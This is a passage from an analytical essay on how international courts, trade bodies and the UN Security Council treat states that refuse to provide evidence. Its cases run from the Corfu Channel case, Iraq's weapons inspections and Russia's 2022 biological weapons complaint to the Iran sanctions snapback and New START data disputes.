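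The judges then considered Albania's conduct and what its lookouts could have seen. Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired at passing ships. Once it knew about the minefield, it protested to the UN about the British minesweepers but not about whoever had mined its waters, and it opened no inquiry. The Court's experts estimated that laying the mines took two to two and a half hours, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. When the experts tested a small ship without lights on a moonless night, observers at a lookout post could see and hear it. By eleven votes to five, the Court held Albania responsible for the explosions because it must have known of the mines and had not warned the ships.

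Judge Zoričić objected that Albania had a new government with no experience of international practice, so nobody could infer much from its attitude. He also pointed out that the Court did not know when the mines were laid or what the weather was. The objection about inexperience would apply to many silent governments. The experiment at the lookout post partly answers this objection, because the result did not depend on Albania's diplomacy, though it rests on the assumption that the lookouts were at their posts.

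However, Britain was not entitled to collect the evidence itself. It defended its minesweeping partly as a way to secure the mines before anyone removed them, but the judges unanimously held that the operation had violated Albania's sovereignty. They treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance for Britain.

The British refusal concerned naval orders called XCU, which a report by the *Volage*'s commander had mentioned. Albania claimed that the warships' passage on 22 October had also violated its sovereignty. When the Court asked for the orders, Britain pleaded naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. The Court said it could not draw from the refusal "any conclusions differing from those to which the actual events gave rise". It found, by fourteen votes to two, that the passage had not violated Albania's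 sovereignty.

Britain has since released the orders, and *The Corfu Channel Case* (Carty, 2004) uses government archives to show why it had withheld them. The orders described the passage as a test of Albania's reaction. The navy had selected targets on the coast and had already photographed Albanian defences from the air, although Britain had denied to the Security Council that it had carried out any such reconnaissance. The Attorney General, Sir Hartley Shawcross, at first favoured disclosure and warned that a refusal might look even more sinister than the orders. He later concluded that the orders would probably cost Britain its damages, and he reluctantly went along with suppressing them. In January 1949 the Admiralty privately conceded that its security objections were not strong enough to rule out showing the orders to the judges alone. Carty concludes that the government was worried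 about losing the case rather than about security.

An adverse inference would have been only partly right. The judges could have correctly inferred that the orders looked bad for Britain and that secrecy was largely a pretext. But they might have been wrong to infer that the passage was unlawful, because they accepted that a state may sail through a strait partly to test whether another state will respect its rights. Carty therefore thinks the deception was probably unnecessary, though the plans for retaliation might have changed some votes.

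### The blacked-out minutes in the Bosnian case

In 2007 the Court again avoided drawing an inference, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over genocide in the war of 1992–95. Bosnia wanted the full minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, the top body controlling the Yugoslav army. It had only redacted copies, and Serbia maintained that the missing passages were military secrets. Bosnia argued that the refusal should reverse the burden of proof, especially on whether the genocide was attributable to Serbia.

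The International Court of Justice (2007) declined both of Bosnia's requests for the full minutes, observing that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the UN war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The Court said it had "not failed to note" the suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions, but did not say whether it drew any. Article 49 of its Statute allows the Court to call for documents and requires it to take formal note of any refusal, but the Court never called for the minutes, so it had no formal refusal to note.

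An inference was less useful to Bosnia because the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges this serious. It found that Serbia had not committed genocide or been complicit in it, but had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica and to punish those responsible.

The Court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, dissented. IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* quotes his regret that the Court did not use its power to obtain the documents, which he reasonably expected to shed light on the case. Serbia seems to have had a motive besides security. In a press report reproduced in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*, lawyers said that Belgrade had openly sought the deletions to protect its position before the Court. Balkan Witness lists later articles that use published transcripts to argue that the judgment may have been wrong.

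The Court's reason for not requesting the unredacted minutes was weak, because other evidence, however extensive, is a poor substitute for a record of what Serbia's leaders discussed among themselves. But a motive to conceal the passages is not evidence of what they contained, and an inference alone could hardly have proved genocidal intent conclusively.

The judges could instead have offered to read the minutes in private. According to Völkerrechtsblog, in *Guyana v. Suriname* and the Chagos case the tribunal or an expert it had appointed examined secret documents behind closed doors. This is a judicial form of managed access. If Serbia had refused such an offer, its plea of secrecy would have been much less convincing. Scharf and Day (2012), in *The International Court of Justice's Treatment of Circumstantial Evidence and Adverse Inferences*, call for the Court to handle such questions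 more coherently.

### Why trade bodies infer more readily

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is more willing to draw adverse inferences. In the late 1990s Brazil complained that Canada was illegally subsidising exports of regional jets. The WTO panel asked Canada for details of how its state export-credit agency had financed a sale to an American airline. Canada declined, citing commercial confidentiality, and the panel drew no inference. In 1999, in *Canada – Aircraft*, the WTO's Appellate Body held that members have a duty to answer a panel's requests for information, and that a panel may draw adverse inferences when a member refuses. It described such an inference as a conclusion from the facts rather than a punishment. The Appellate Body said it might well have drawn one itself, but it let the panel's decision stand because it was within the panel's discretion.

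The WTO's subsidies agreement is more explicit. Annex V provides a 60-day process for gathering evidence when one member claims another's subsidies have seriously harmed its interests. If a member does not cooperate, the panel may complete the record with the best information otherwise available, and it "should draw adverse inferences". Before doing either, the panel must consider advice from the official who oversaw the process on whether the requests were reasonable and what efforts the parties made to comply. In the dispute over subsidies to Boeing, the United States prevented this process from starting. The Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that it starts automatically once the complaining member requests it and the WTO sets up a panel.

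In anti-dumping cases, which concern goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices, the party asked for data is usually a company. The importing country's authorities send exporters detailed questionnaires. If an exporter withholds necessary information, Article 6.8 of the Anti-Dumping Agreement allows the authorities to decide on the "facts available", which can include figures supplied by the industry that complained. Under the agreement, a company may do worse by not cooperating, but the authorities must treat second-hand figures with special care and should not disregard imperfect data from a company that did its best.

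Silence is stronger evidence in anti-dumping cases. An exporter normally knows its own prices, and those figures will usually show whether it was dumping. It can submit secret data in confidence, and the other side sees only a summary. Innocent refusals should therefore be fairly rare, though a small company may stay silent because answering the questionnaire would cost more than its exports are worth.

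Mistakes also do less harm in trade. A wrong inference may produce an excessive duty, which the authorities can later correct, whereas one about weapons may contribute to sanctions or a war. If accusing an innocent state does as much damage as missing a violator, it makes sense to act once a breach is more likely than not. If a false accusation does nine times as much damage, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, and no refusal in the table makes a breach that likely.

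The WTO's members agreed to these rules in advance, and its panellists serve as individuals, whereas governments make the decisions in arms-control bodies. Anti-dumping authorities are less neutral, since they belong to the country whose industry complained, and exporters often accuse them of using the "facts available" as a penalty. Even in trade, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A party asked for data could make the same claim in almost any dispute about weapons.

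### Iraq: real obstruction, no stockpiles

Iraq's record supports both sides of the argument. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required it to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any nuclear weapons work. Iraq declared some of this and hid the rest. UN inspectors later discovered that it had imported tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for much of it. They correctly suspected a biological weapons programme. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but did not admit putting them into weapons until after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected in August.

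By then most of the forbidden weapons no longer existed. In the summer of 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed many of those it had hidden, without inspectors present and without keeping full records. Even if Iraq told the truth about the destruction, it could not prove it, and after four years of lies few outsiders would believe it.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002 under Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA. Iraq gave them a declaration of about 12,000 pages that resolved few of the open questions. Iraq also handed over an air force document that its officials had taken back from an inspector in 1998. The document indicated that Iraq had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had claimed, which left roughly 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. In February 2003 Blix warned the Security Council not to jump to the conclusion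 that the agent still existed, though he could not exclude the possibility.

The United States and its allies invaded in March. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Iraq had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological agents when American forces occupied Baghdad in April, though it did have a limited number of prohibited missiles. American troops later found thousands of chemical munitions from before 1991, most of them decayed. Iraq's failure to give a full account was itself a breach, because the resolution required one. But many governments had wrongly concluded from that failure that Iraq still had large stocks.

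Saddam Hussein's most discussed motive was deterrence. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had feared revealing his weakness to Iran more than he feared the American response. National Security Archive (2012) considers these interviews probably the best available evidence of his thinking. Still, a prisoner awaiting trial had reason to present his past decisions as shrewd. Iraq also officially denied having any weapons and let inspectors back in, which would have undermined a deliberate bluff.

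Other motives are at least as plausible. Saddam feared for his own safety, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. He also had little to gain from a full account. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that sanctions should not end merely because Iraq complied with its weapons obligations.

Saddam Hussein may also have misjudged how others would read his conduct. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that he greatly overestimated the CIA's ability to spy. If he believed that Washington already knew he had no stockpiles, he had less reason to prove it. According to Pincus (2012), a 2006 CIA review also found that he had misjudged the inspectors' abilities and the likely American response. The argument from silence is less reliable when the requested party does not realise how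 suspicious its silence looks.

That CIA review also faulted the agency's analysts for failing to view Iraq's behaviour from the perspective of a paranoid dictatorship. In effect, they had underestimated how often such a government would obstruct inspectors without having weapons to hide. The WMD Commission, a panel appointed by President George W. Bush, described Iraq's real and sophisticated efforts at concealment, and those efforts made the mistake easier to make. But an analyst who expects concealment can treat a lack of evidence as a further sign of it, and then almost nothing can count in the accused state's favour.

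The analysts also began with a high estimate. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, recalled in an essay on the Brookings website (2016) that an earlier generation had thought Iraq much further from a nuclear weapon than inspectors found it to be after the Gulf War. The agency therefore had reason to avoid missing another programme. A review commissioned by the CIA found that its analysis had relied heavily on information from before the inspectors left in late 1998. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that analysts had failed to allow for the decay of old stocks. Iraq's obstruction therefore probably added less to their confidence than their existing beliefs did.

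Between November 2002 and March 2003, Blix's teams carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites and found no such stocks. Some of these visits followed tips from intelligence agencies, and Blix later said that the tips had led to only a few finds, none of them chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Each refusal had raised the estimated probability that the stocks existed, and each unsuccessful search of a suspected site should have lowered it somewhat.

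## Complaints to the Security Council

The inspectors in Iraq had unusual powers because the UN Security Council had ordered the country to disarm. In most disputes over weapons treaties, the Council plays no part until a party that suspects a breach lodges a complaint or a treaty body votes to refer the case to it. The Council can then give orders that no treaty body can, but its fifteen members do not have to act.

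### A party's complaint and a treaty body's referral

Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a party that "finds" another party in breach may complain to the Security Council. The complaint should include all possible evidence and ask the Council to consider the matter. Every party promises to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens, and the Council must report the results to all parties. The duty to cooperate goes further than the duty to consult, since a state could hardly claim to cooperate with investigators while withholding what they needed. But it applies only once the Council opens an investigation, and the Council has never opened one under this article.

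A government can complain without anyone else's agreement, so it can act quickly, but the Security Council receives a charge that only that government may believe. When the IAEA refers a case, its inspectors have already reported their findings and a majority of its Board has voted for referral. For example, the September 2026 referral of Iran included Director General Grossi's latest report, according to IntelliNews. The OPCW's Executive Council can also take grave and urgent cases directly to the Security Council.

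Under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, on peaceful settlement, the Council can investigate a dispute and recommend a solution. Under Chapter VII, once it has found a threat to the peace, it can order a state to hand over data or admit inspectors, ban trade with it, or authorise force. UN members must carry out the Council's binding decisions, so the Council can require a state to disclose information that it never promised to share in any treaty.

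### Nine votes, the veto and the duty to abstain

A resolution needs nine votes, so a draft with eight fails even if nobody opposes it. A permanent member's vote against a draft counts as a veto only if at least nine members support the draft. Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, also take nine votes, but no member can veto them, so nine members can have a complaint discussed even if a permanent member objects.

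However, a permanent member can usually veto an investigation. In 1945 the great powers explained that an investigation might start a chain of events ending in enforcement, so each of them should be able to stop it. The Council avoided a veto in 1959, when Laos accused North Vietnam of aggression. It sent a subcommittee of four Council members to collect information, and the Council's president ruled, over Soviet objections, that this decision was procedural and so could not be vetoed. The subcommittee could ask questions and receive documents, but no state was required to answer it.

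Article 27(3) of the Charter also limits the veto. When the Council takes decisions under Chapter VI, a party to the dispute "shall abstain from voting". If members observed this rule, a permanent member could not veto an inquiry into its own conduct. Britain did observe it in 1947, when the Council discussed the mines in the Corfu Channel. The Soviet Union, which was not a party to that dispute, then vetoed a draft finding that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. About two weeks later the Council recommended that Britain and Albania take the case to the International Court of Justice.

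Members have since largely stopped observing the rule. Lawyers usually say that a member last clearly followed it in 1960, when Argentina did not vote on its complaint that Israel had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina. The rule is easy to avoid because it applies only to parties to a "dispute", and a government can maintain that the Council is discussing a wider "situation" or that it is not a party. Norway argued that Russia should have abstained, in the spirit of the Charter, from the February 2022 vote on its invasion of Ukraine, but Russia's veto still counted.

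Even strict observance would give an accuser limited help, because it would cover an investigation under Chapter VI but not a binding order under Chapter VII. An accused permanent member could allow the inquiry and then veto any demand based on its findings.

### Russia's complaint of 2022

Russia was the first state to use Article VI. On 6 March 2022, ten days after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it said its forces had found evidence of American-funded biological weapons work there. The US Department of Defense had paid for years to improve Ukrainian laboratories that study and detect dangerous diseases. The United States and Ukraine denied that any of this work was for weapons. Russia had called four formal Council meetings on the subject by mid-October, according to *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council.

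Russia also requested a consultative meeting under Article V and sent written questions to both governments. It asked about the disease strains in the laboratories, the samples sent abroad, and why the United States had granted a patent for a drone that releases infected mosquitoes. A government can answer questions about strains and shipments from its records. The patent question was less useful because a patent office can grant a patent for an invention that nobody has built.

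The meeting opened on 26 August and resumed from 5 to 9 September, in private and without summary records. According to the *BWC Formal Consultative Meeting Final report* (BWC States Parties, 2022), 89 parties took part. Russia presented its questions on 5 September, and Ukraine and the United States replied that day and the next. Forty-two national statements followed, some of them on behalf of several states. The parties could not agree on an outcome, but they agreed to welcome the fact that the three governments "had sought to clarify their positions". By joining in this wording, Russia acknowledged that Ukraine and the United States had tried to answer its questions, but not that they had succeeded.

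On 24 October Russia complained to the Council that the two governments had not supplied the "necessary explanations". It attached a draft resolution to set up a commission of all fifteen Council members, which would investigate and report by 30 November, in time for the Convention's review conference. Members discussed the draft on 26 and 31 October, and some wanted it to spell out the commission's mandate and methods, since it would set a precedent. Security Council Report notes that Russia put the text to a vote unchanged.

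The vote took place on 2 November. Russia and China voted in favour, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The draft needed nine votes in favour and received two, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had a veto, and the three votes against it did not count as vetoes. Applying the duty to abstain would not have changed the result. If Russia and the United States had both abstained as parties to a dispute, only China would have voted for the inquiry.

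A more careful draft might have won more votes. Before the vote, Gabon, Ghana and Kenya had all expressed some openness to an independent investigation. Mexico did not object in principle to an Article VI inquiry, and the United Arab Emirates wanted wider agreement on when and how to hold one. If those five, Brazil and India had all voted in favour, the draft would have had exactly the nine votes it needed, and the three Western votes against it would have counted as vetoes. Russia therefore probably could not have won with any draft, but the one it submitted prevented it from showing that only the vetoes stood in its way.

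### A refusal, or an accuser who rejects every answer?

Russia and the United States gave incompatible accounts of the September meeting. In UN Security Council's *9180th meeting* (2022), the official record of the vote, the American representative said her country and Ukraine had gone through the allegations "point by point". China's representative said Russia had asked a set of questions that nobody answered, according to the UN (2022) summary of the same debate. Many of the September meeting's working papers are public, but no official compared the questions with the answers, so the Council was choosing between two accounts of whether a refusal had happened.

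Several members wanted the accuser to meet a standard of evidence first. Mexico called for credible evidence, and Norway for "probable cause", the standard American police must meet before many searches. Ghana asked for a compelling prima facie case, meaning evidence strong enough to justify an inquiry unless someone rebuts it. Such a test would exclude baseless charges. Norway studied the documents attached to Russia's complaint and thought they pointed to peaceful cooperation.

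The standard of evidence has to stay low, however, because the party asked for data may hold the evidence that would prove the charge. In 1980, for example, the United States knew of the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk and of the military institute there. Those two facts should be enough to open an inquiry. If the Council had required proof of a weapons programme, the Soviet Union would have avoided investigation by refusing to provide data.

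It also helps if someone outside the dispute has confirmed the fact that needs explaining. In the Navalny case, OPCW laboratories had confirmed the poison in 2020, so Russia's empty answer left a known event unexplained. In the Ukrainian case, UN disarmament officials repeatedly said they knew of no biological weapons programme in the country. They had no mandate or staff to look for one, so their statements were weak evidence that none existed, but no independent finding supported Russia's allegation either.

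The accuser's conduct can show whether any answer would satisfy it. An accuser that wants information should be able to name a fact that would settle its doubt and accept a neutral party to check it. Russia proposed a commission on which both it and the United States would sit. Mexico objected that no state can be "judge and jury" on a body that claims to be independent, and thought 28 days was far too short for the work. Norway found it deeply problematic that Russia had drafted the resolution on its own complaint. Russia replied that its critics had already reached their own conclusions and were afraid of an inquiry.

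That reply had some merit. The United States had called Russia's questions insincere and declined to spend more time on them, and an accused state can dismiss honest questions in the same way. Ghana held that only further assessment by the relevant institutions could settle what Ukraine's programmes were for. Independent experts visiting the laboratories could have tested Russia's charges without Russia's participation, but the war would have made visits dangerous, and Russia might have rejected the results.

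None of these tests is decisive, and a government acting in good faith can fail one of them. Russia failed all of them, so the ten abstentions are better read as a judgement on the complaint than as neutrality about biological weapons. Ireland and Albania, for example, abstained and said that Russia had produced no credible evidence. The vote did not establish whether the laboratories had done weapons work, because nobody had investigated them.

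### Iran, 2006–15: orders with the great powers united

The Council has done much more about Iran. The IAEA Board first reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, after Iran failed to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran responded by ending its voluntary application of the Additional Protocol, so the referral at first reduced inspectors' access. Over the next four years the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran.

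| Date | Resolution | For–against–abstaining | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2006 | 1696 | 14–1–0 | Demanded that Iran suspend enrichment within a month |
| 23 December 2006 | 1737 | 15–0–0 | Banned sensitive nuclear and missile trade, froze assets and set up a sanctions committee |
| 24 March 2007 | 1747 | 15–0–0 | Banned Iranian arms exports and froze more assets |
| 3 March 2008 | 1803 | 14–0–1 | Added travel bans and called for cargo inspections |
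| 27 September 2008 | 1835 | 15–0–0 | Repeated the earlier demands without new sanctions |
| 9 June 2010 | 1929 | 12–2–1 | Banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran and set up a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |

Russia and China voted for all six resolutions. These went beyond Iran's safeguards agreement, which did not forbid enrichment under inspection. Resolution 1929 also ordered Iran to give the IAEA access without delay to all the sites, equipment, people and documents the agency requested, a much stronger obligation than any treaty clause on consultation or clarification imposes.

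Iran did not obey. In the spring of 2006 it was enriching uranium with a single chain of 164 centrifuges, and by late 2013 it had installed roughly 19,000. In early 2012 inspectors asked to visit a building at the Parchin military base where they suspected past work on explosives. Iran did not let the IAEA's Director General enter until September 2015, two months after it concluded a nuclear deal with the Council's permanent members and Germany.

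The sanctions probably helped to bring about that deal. American and European restrictions on Iran's oil sales and banks did more economic damage than the UN measures, but the UN resolutions gave other countries a reason to accept those restrictions. Critics can reply that Iran's nuclear capacity grew greatly in the years after the Council first demanded a halt. Iran also provided more access in exchange for a promise to lift the sanctions, rather than because the Council had ordered it to.

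### The sanctions that returned without a new vote

In July 2015 the Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which suspended the earlier sanctions but included a way to restore them. The Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to punish Iran for cheating. The negotiators therefore reversed the effect of the veto through a procedure known as "snapback":

1. A government that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by another participant.
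2. A 30-day period begins. During this time the Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which its president must submit if no other member does.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions return.

The sanctions return by default unless the Security Council adopts a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member can therefore use its veto to restore them, but not to prevent their return.

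France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure in August 2025. South Korea, as Council president, submitted the required resolution, and on 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, according to Iran International. A week later the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months, again with four votes in favour (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*, 2025). The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

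Both drafts failed for lack of votes, as Russia's had in 2022, so Britain and France did not need their vetoes. But they relied on sanctions returning by default, because Russia and China could have vetoed a new sanctions resolution, however many other members supported it.

Russia and China argue that the sanctions never returned, because the European governments had broken the deal themselves and so lost the right to start the procedure. CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster, also says the Europeans bypassed the deal's own dispute process, which allows 35 days for talks before a case goes to the Council. The Europeans had begun that process in January 2020, when they accused Iran of exceeding the deal's limits, but it had settled nothing. CGTN's objection therefore depends partly on whether they had to repeat the process more than five years later.

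The complaint about the European governments' own conduct has some basis, since in October 2023 they kept sanctions that the deal had scheduled for removal. Council members had also challenged a government's right to restore the sanctions before. When the United States tried in August 2020, thirteen of the other fourteen members objected, most of them because it had left the deal two years earlier. The European governments had a stronger case because they had never left, and Resolution 2231 does not expressly require a government to have kept to the deal before it can notify the Council. But neither the deal nor the resolution appointed anyone to rule on such an objection.

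The UN Secretariat acted as if the sanctions had returned, restoring the sanctions list and the website of the committee set up by Resolution 1737, according to the UN's summary of a June 2026 Council meeting. The committee itself had not met in the year since its revival, Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported, and members never approved the proposed panel of experts. Snapback had avoided a veto, but the committee still needed the cooperation of governments that had opposed restoring the sanctions.

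### After the referral of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to refer Iran's case to the Security Council, whose members had been arguing about procedure for a year. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral lacked a legal basis. At a Council session the next day, the American representative, Jennifer Locetta, rejected Iran's claim that security concerns justified keeping inspectors out. She pointed out that IAEA staff had worked throughout the war in Ukraine, but this did not address Iran's fear that their reports would help an attacker.

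On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended the panel of experts' mandate for a year. Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026) gives the vote as 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. This time the vetoes decided the outcome, because the draft had two more votes than it needed. Governments that recognise the sanctions consider them still in force despite the veto.

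The Council met to discuss the referral on 27 October, 48 days after the Board's vote. Western members and Bahrain had asked for the meeting, and Russia and China objected. The Tehran newspaper Kayhan, citing Iran's state news agency, reports that members approved the meeting in a procedural vote of 11 to 2, with two abstentions. Members had split the same way on holding meetings on Iran in March, June and July, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) and a UN summary of the March debate.

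Grossi urged Iran to provide information and access "without any further delay". The meeting seems to have produced no new order. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any sanctions. On 2 December Iran told the Secretary-General in a letter that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that he had no mandate to report on it, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

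The Council did far less about Iran in 2026 than in 2006, even though the inspectors knew far less about Iran's uranium, mainly because the permanent members no longer agreed. Even without a veto, a new resolution might have added little. If the sanctions did return in 2025, the order in Resolution 1929 to give the IAEA access to everything it requested returned with them, and Iran already denied that it had to obey that order. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in late September that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran opened Parchin in 2015 in much the same way.

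### Investigators that a veto can end

The Council often appoints investigators for a fixed period. Their work ends when that period runs out unless the Council renews their mandate, so a permanent member can stop an investigation by vetoing the renewal. Failure to agree therefore favours the state under investigation, whereas under snapback it favours the accuser.

In August 2015 the Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate, two days before the mechanism reported that Syrian forces were responsible for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. In November Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate, which then ended.

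Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples collected by others. They had indeed not visited the site, and it was reasonable to criticize their methods for this. But Russia was Syria's military ally, and improving the methods would have required extending the investigators' mandate, not ending it. In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. They were able to replace the investigators in this way because no party could veto the decision. The new OPCW team made the findings that later led to Syria's loss of voting rights.

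The North Korean case ended similarly. Since 2009 a panel of experts had reported on breaches of the sanctions imposed over the country's nuclear programme. By early 2024 it was examining reports of North Korean arms shipments to Russia. On 28 March Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining. The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel closed at the end of April.

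In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team. It can publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate, and governments can reject its conclusions on the grounds that its members are North Korea's opponents. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions a similar team as one possibility for Iran. Locetta accused Russia and China of ending expert monitoring to hide their own part in breaking sanctions. The accusation is plausible for Russia in the North Korean case, though she made it while the United States was at war with Iran.

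### The Secretary-General's mechanism

The UN Secretary-General does not need a Council vote to investigate a member state's report that chemical, biological or toxin weapons may have been used. In 1987 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to carry out such investigations, and the Council endorsed this the following year. The Secretary-General can draw on a list of experts and laboratories nominated by governments. Britain had proposed something similar in its 1969 draft of the Biological Weapons Convention, but under the final treaty complaints go only to the Council.

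The investigators still need a country's permission to enter, which a state that believes it has been attacked will often give. Iran invited UN experts in 1984, during its war with Iraq, and they confirmed that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had been used there. In 1981 and 1982, an earlier group examined American charges that communist forces had used toxins in Laos and Cambodia. Both countries refused it entry, so it interviewed refugees in Thailand and reached no firm conclusion. Matthew Meselson, who later studied the Sverdlovsk outbreak, argued that the supposed toxin was bee droppings. If he was right, investigators might have cleared the accused forces had they been allowed in.

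The Syrian case shows how a government can delay an inquiry it requested. In March 2013, Syria asked the Secretary-General to investigate an attack near Aleppo that it blamed on rebels. France and Britain asked him to look at other sites too, and talks over access lasted until August. The team reached Damascus on 18 August, three days before a much larger attack on the suburb of Ghouta. Four days after that attack, under intense international pressure, Syria let the experts go there, and they found clear evidence of sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it.

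In 2022 Norway told the Council that this mechanism must stay independent and free from the veto. But the mechanism could not have resolved Russia's main charge, because it covers the use of weapons and not their development or storage. A state that suspects another of hiding a laboratory or an unused stockpile has to rely on the treaty's own procedures or on the Council.

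## What other parties may do in return

If a treaty's own procedures stall and the Security Council is divided, the other parties can still respond themselves. They can suspend the treaty, take countermeasures, vote to remove some of the refusing state's rights as a member, or withdraw. These responses differ in their thresholds and in their effects on the duty to provide the data.

| Response | Condition | Is refusal of data enough? | Refusing state's duty to provide data |
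|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension for material breach | Breach of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose | Only if the data are essential to that purpose | Stops while the suspension lasts |
| Countermeasures | Any breach | Yes, but the response must be proportionate | Continues |
| Loss of membership rights | Whatever the treaty specifies, usually including a vote | Only if the treaty allows it | Continues |
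| Withdrawal | The departing state's judgement that its supreme interests are at risk | In practice, yes | Ends towards the state that leaves |

### The rules on each response

Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules on suspension. If one side commits a material breach of a two-party treaty, the other may suspend or end all or part of it. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty with many parties, the others can suspend it by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach specially affects can suspend it only between itself and the offender. Any innocent party can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of all the rest. The drafters were thinking of disarmament treaties, where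 a state that keeps its promise may be in danger if another secretly arms.

A late industry declaration would not meet this test, but stopping all reports and inspections would come much closer, at least if the other parties need them to check compliance with the treaty's limits. Article 65 of the Convention also requires a state that wants to suspend a treaty to notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons, and normally allow them at least three months to object.

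Countermeasures have a lower threshold but more limits. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the usual rules in 2001. A state must first call on the offender to comply, give notice of its plans and offer to negotiate, though it may act at once if its rights are in urgent danger. It must aim to bring the offender back into compliance, not to punish it. The measures should be reversible as far as possible, and must end once the offender complies. They must also be proportionate to the injury. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had wrongly abandoned a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, but that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately by diverting most of the Danube.

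Withholding data in return is easiest to justify when the treaty has only two parties. A countermeasure may be aimed only at the state that broke the rules, but declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention go to the OPCW and are available to the other parties. A government that withheld its declarations because of Russia's conduct would also break its duty to nearly 200 states that had done nothing wrong. Nor could it respond with chemical weapons, which the Convention bans under any circumstances.

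A state can lose membership rights only if the treaty or the organisation's rules provide for it. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that leaves a question unanswered can face this penalty only after the Executive Council has demanded an answer by a deadline and the state has missed it. The Conference then decides, on the Council's recommendation, whether to impose the penalty.

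A party can withdraw from a treaty without the others' agreement. Modern Diplomacy's *Why Russia's suspension of participation in New START augurs badly* (2023) quotes New START's withdrawal clause, which is typical. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and it must describe those events in its notice. Each state judges this for itself, so it can cite a refusal to provide data as its reason. The United States, for example, left the INF Treaty in 2019 over a missile that Russia would not explain to its satisfaction. But withdrawal also ends the leaving state's right to the data, so it is a poor response for a government that still wants them.

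### New START: two governments withhold data

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The two governments exchanged full data on their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. By February 2023 they had exchanged 25,449 notifications and carried out 328 inspections, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in the *American Journal of International Law*.

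The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. On 8 August 2022 the United States announced that it intended to carry out an inspection, and within a day Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt. Russia complained that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors from flying to the United States. In November Russia also postponed a session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, days before it was due to start. The treaty required the session to take place within 45 days of the proposed date, but Russia refused to reschedule it.

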